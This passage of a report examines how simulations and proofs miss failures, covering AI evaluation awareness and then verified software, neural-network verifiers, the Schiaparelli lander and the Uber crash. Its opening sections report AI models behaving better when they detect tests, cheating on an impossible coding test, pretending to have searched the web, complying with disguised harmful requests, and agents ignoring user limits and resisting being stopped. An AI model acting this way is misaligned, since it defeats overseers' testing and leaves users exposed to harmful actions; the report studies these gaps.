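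When an agent recognises that it is being tested, the test can miss most of its failures. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99 percent of the time. It will misbehave in only 0.02 percent of test runs. Testers would need about 15,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, compared with about 150 if the agent never recognised tests. If all 15,000 runs were clean, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.02 percent, one hundredth of the true rate.

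The error may also be worst for agents with bad intentions, which are the ones the test most needs to catch, because they have a reason to hide their intentions when they recognise a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that if the model had come out of training misaligned, we should expect the assessments to be less reliable than other evidence suggests. Ordinary simulator errors don't depend on the agent's intentions in this way. For example, a driving simulator that models tyre grip incorrectly does so for both good and bad drivers.

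*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic report, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The decision seems reasonable, though it leaves the developer with no outside assessment.

### What happens when tests become more realistic

If models behave well because they recognise tests, a more realistic test should reveal more misconduct. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on 149 scenarios. They had the auditor draft four versions of each move before making it. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft, and the auditor revised it. After two such rounds, the copy chose the version that looked most like real use.

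The realism score is how often a model, shown a test transcript and a real one, judges the test more realistic. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent. The method raised the score from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 14 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests were still easy to spot. Misconduct scores rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5.

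In an earlier version of the experiment, which had more rounds of criticism, graders scored each transcript for misconduct. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose from 23 to 36 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 10 to 18 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 14 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.7, though the Opus increase could be chance. Mentions of being tested fell sharply for all three models, including a drop from 13 to 2 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

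The method also changed the requests in the tests, so the results don't establish that the models had behaved better earlier because they suspected a test. In the ordinary tests, the harm was explicit and the models refused. In the realistic ones, it was hidden inside routine work or introduced gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along even after noting the problem in its reasoning. The experiment can't show whether it did so because it no longer suspected a test or because the request was more tempting. The auditor also strayed further from its assigned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's score fell even in the tests that stayed on topic.

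Either way, the ordinary tests seem to have produced both kinds of error. GPT-5.5 took drastic actions in them that disappeared in more realistic conditions, while Sonnet 4.6 showed compliance in the more realistic conditions that the ordinary tests missed.

Kissane and colleagues got a different result. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a programming task with a test that no correct program could pass, told it not to alter the test, and measured how often it cheated. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. With 50 runs in each condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a change of 10 percentage points. The researchers also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. The judge still identified the more realistic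 test two times in three, so it may not have been convincing enough.

Realism also costs money that testers could spend on longer searches. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on extra turns and branches, the worst branch showed more misconduct than the realistic tests. They recommend the longer search for finding as much misconduct as possible, and realism when testers worry that a model is hiding it.

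### Comparing simulated failures with live ones

The best direct check so far comes from the replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, then measured the actual rates after its release. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the release. Across this and earlier releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

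That is less impressive than it sounds, because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same in only 11 of 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. It was more useful where the rate changed by at least half, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, so the simulation missed about 95 percent of them. Evaluation awareness is an unlikely explanation, since replayed conversations looked no more like tests to GPT-5.2 than real ones did. Most of the error remained when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, and it came from differences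 between the replay system and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Forecasts like these cover common, mostly minor misbehaviour. Severe failures are known only from individual incidents. Li and colleagues' survey cites a 2026 report of agents that took destructive actions after losing an instruction. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so during long tasks it summarises what came before, and the summary can drop a rule such as "confirm before acting". Agents that lost instructions this way ignored explicit limits from their users and resisted attempts to stop them. None of the 40 benchmarks in the survey tests for this, so it is the simplest kind of missed failure, in which the simulated world leaves out the condition that causes it.

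An incident like this proves that the failure can happen outside a test, so the testers did not just invent it. But one incident is very little help in checking a simulated failure rate. If a benchmark reports that agents fail in 20 percent of such situations, one live case is consistent with a real rate of 1, 20 or 90 percent, because nobody has counted the situations in which an agent lost the instruction and did no harm. Reported incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because people notice a deleted mailbox but may never notice that an agent skipped an approval step and reported that everything was fine.

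A failure in real use may not show why the agent failed. The same bad action could come from a lost instruction, a misleading tool response or a deliberate choice, and only a deliberate choice would support a finding of scheming from a simulation. With full logs, a developer could restart the agent many times from just before the incident and count how often it repeats the action. That would give a failure rate for one real situation, provided the restored tools behave as they did during the incident.

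The absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret, because companies rarely know that a situation arose unless something went wrong. If an agent failed in 59 percent of simulated tests, and a company knew that the same situation had arisen five times in real use without a failure, it would have reason to seriously doubt the simulated rate. At that rate, five passes in a row would have only about a 1 percent chance.

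## Deployed systems that failed after a proof or a simulation campaign

When a system fails after passing a proof or a test campaign, investigators can often work out which assumption was false. Some of the clearest evidence about simulation comes from accident inquiries, while much of the evidence about proofs comes from researchers who searched for errors in prototypes and small neural networks.

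### Bugs around a verified core

A distributed system is a group of computers that share data and have to keep it consistent even when machines crash or the network loses messages. The rules they follow, called the protocol, are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes of such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Their developers had proved the code correct with software that checks every step of the proof.

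The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and used a program that caused network and disk faults, such as duplicated messages or interrupted writes. They also checked each system for bugs found in the others or known from unverified systems. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. None were in the verified protocols, although the researchers had looked specifically for protocol errors.

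| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | The server erases its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashes, the tool reports that the code has passed |

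The world model in these proofs described the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users, and a repeated one could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but this is little help to someone running the server on a real network.

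One of the 11 shim-layer bugs appeared in code that a tool had generated directly from verified code. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of memory and crashed that second server. The proof covered the function's output but not the memory it needed.

The specification bug in the table did no harm to the running system, because IronFleet did filter out repeated requests. But when the researchers changed seven lines to disable the filter, the program still passed verification. The developers said they already knew the specification didn't cover this, and they did not consider it a bug.

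Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems to see how often protocols go wrong without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. At that rate, about 2 percent, a sample of 16 bugs would contain no protocol bugs about 70 percent of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the proofs worked. But most of those reports concern features that the prototypes lack, such as management tools. Among reports about communication, recovery, logging and the protocol itself, 12 of 58 were protocol bugs. At that rate, a sample of 11 bugs would contain no protocol bugs only about 8 percent of the time. This comparison is rough, because users' reports and a deliberate search reveal different kinds of bugs, but together with the eight months of searching it is fairly good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

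The researchers ran the actual programs, so their tests found bugs that the proofs had missed. Tests on a simulated network that never repeats a message would have missed the Chapar bug too. The researchers turned their methods into a toolkit that focuses on where verified and unverified code meet and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

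### Network proofs that ignored rounding

Researchers often try to prove that a neural network that classifies images is robust, meaning that no change to an image below a stated size will change the network's answer. Most of these proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1.

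Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to break proofs in three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier has proved the network robust, and darken it until the verifier can only just prove this.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change to that image that comes closest to altering the network's answer.
3. Add tiny random changes, staying within the permitted size, until rounding errors alter the answer.

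They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, using five implementations of the network's calculations on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. All five implementations failed at least a few times. The worst, which uses a faster method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

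The images were unusual because darkening them had reduced the safety margin almost to zero. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its conservatism left enough margin to absorb the rounding, although Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof for a network they designed themselves.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the same problem in a certifier whose code had been formally verified. The certifier calculates the fastest rate at which the network's scores can change as the image changes. It approves an image if the top answer's lead is larger than that rate times the permitted change. On three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only for changes at least tens of thousands of times smaller than those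 people usually test for.

An attacker who controls the network can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every number entering the last layer of the digit network and cancelled the effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors big enough to outweigh the small differences that decide the answer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. The true counts may be higher because the search could miss counterexamples.

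Some verifiers now allow for rounding, but they usually certify fewer inputs as a result. Murray calculates the largest possible rounding error and requires the top answer to lead by that much more, just as the earlier rule requires a margin larger than the model's error. On the normal digit network, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified falls only from 95.4 to 95.2 percent. On a network for small colour photographs, it falls from 36.0 to 17.0 percent, or to 27.5 percent with extra measurements before release. On the tampered networks, the new method certifies nothing, which is the safe result.

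Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume exact arithmetic. Tools that check ordinary computer programs do model rounding, but they perform poorly on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 percent, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) found that none of the verifiers it tested was reliable for networks as people actually run them.

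Testing the finished network on its intended hardware avoids this gap because the test uses the same arithmetic as the deployed system, but it can't try every permitted change to an image.

### The Schiaparelli lander

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars after its computer behaved as if it had already landed. According to the agency's inquiry board, one of the main causes was that engineers had modelled the parachute's motion with too little uncertainty, so they expected much gentler movements than the lander experienced (*ExoMars 2016: Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry*, 2017).

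When the parachute opened at supersonic speed, the lander swung back and forth faster than its rotation sensor could measure. For about a second, the sensor reported its maximum value, and the software calculated the lander's orientation as though it were turning steadily at that rate. The calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which made the lander appear nearly upside down.

The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. The software didn't check whether a negative altitude made sense. It released the parachute, fired the braking engines for about three seconds instead of the planned thirty, and switched on equipment meant for use on the ground. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres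 up, and it hit the surface at roughly 540 km/h.

This was a missed failure. The model left out the violent swinging, so it behaved like an under-approximation. The simulation of the control system was much better. It reproduced the false altitude when engineers later gave it the faulty sensor readings, and it could probably have shown the same failure before launch if anyone had given it a wide enough range of parachute motion.

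A proof would also have missed the failure if it assumed the same gentle parachute motion. Allowing the sensor to stay at its maximum for any length of time in the proof might have exposed the failure, and no one would have had to predict how a parachute behaves at supersonic speed. Engineers can do this when a component has a known range of outputs, as a sensor does. The board also criticised how the software handled the sensor's maximum value and how little protection it had against faults, so there were possible remedies besides a better parachute model.

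### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system's design did not account for people doing that.

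The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers.

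The car's own prediction software made the false assumption about where people cross roads. Tests and proofs based on the same assumption would also leave out the pedestrian's path, which the earlier over-approximation would have included because it lets a pedestrian move in any direction. The investigators described a gap in the design rather than a simulated test that the car had passed, so the crash is not a measurement of simulator error.

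Uber later ran the car's sensor recordings through a revised version of the software. According to the company, the new version recognised Herzberg from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Recordings like these make a good regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. But a pass shows only that the new software handles this crash, and it may not handle another pedestrian who does something else unexpected.

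### What testers do not trust simulation to show

Companies that test self-driving cars know that their simulators are imperfect and choose what to use them for accordingly. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator by how well it suited its purpose, not by its overall realism. A simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route or controls its speed but unsuitable for testing what the car sees.

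The interviewees were most doubtful about simulated sensors, because materials, reflections, lighting and shadows are difficult or expensive to reproduce. They also said that software simulation cannot reveal hardware failures or realistic delays, so they test those with physical components or a complete vehicle. Newer methods that reconstruct scenes from camera images produce more realistic results, but they still have trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

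According to one engineer, a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a car's computer. As with the robustness proofs, the developers checked a slightly different network from the one they released. Engineers can reduce the risk by repeating the simulated tests on the converted network.

Both kinds of error came up in the interviews. One participant said that automatically generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic, which would produce false alarms. Another described serious failures that happen only occasionally and that testers can't reproduce under the same conditions. A team could wrongly dismiss these failures as spurious, as could have happened in the track trials with the hesitating pedestrian. The interviewees offered no general solution.

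The list of distrusted effects would not have helped much in Tempe, where the sensors detected Herzberg in time. The problem there was coverage, meaning which situations the developers had considered. The interviewees also worried about coverage. They added new scenarios from road data but had no established way to tell when a collection was complete enough. Some decided when to stop testing partly from experience, and time and money also played a part.

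Nine practitioners are too few to represent the industry, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. The researchers did not check the practitioners' accounts against company records, and some of the more specific points came from only one or two people.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

Investigators examined Schiaparelli and the Uber car because both had crashed. If a lander with a poor parachute model lands safely, nobody opens an inquiry into the model's errors. This selection bias affects the distributed systems less, because Fonseca and colleagues chose the three systems before searching them for bugs. The robustness cases lie in between, because Jia and Rinard started with randomly chosen images that had passed verification, then deliberately moved them to where the proof was weakest.

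Accident inquiries are also one-sided, because a crash can reveal a missed failure but not a false alarm. It would be very useful to know whether Schiaparelli's engineers saw a simulated crash and dismissed it as unrealistic, but few accounts of accidents record how many simulated failures engineers had discarded earlier. A team that wastes months on false alarms may leave no public record. So these cases show that missed failures can do serious damage, but not that they are more common than false alarms.

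These cases can't be used to compare the failure rates of proofs and tests, because sixteen bugs in three prototypes, 82 broken proofs out of 320 attempts, one lost spacecraft and one fatal crash are counts of different things. A comparison would require knowing how many similar systems had passed a proof or a simulation campaign and how much each had been used.

The closest thing to a fair comparison of verified and unverified systems comes from compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, according to Fonseca and colleagues. CompCert, a formally verified compiler, had 11 of them, compared with an average of about 30 per compiler. But compilers differ in size and in how much testing they have already had, so the proof may not explain the whole difference. Compilers also operate in far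 simpler surroundings than cars do, and nobody has run a similar comparison on cars with and without a proof of safety.
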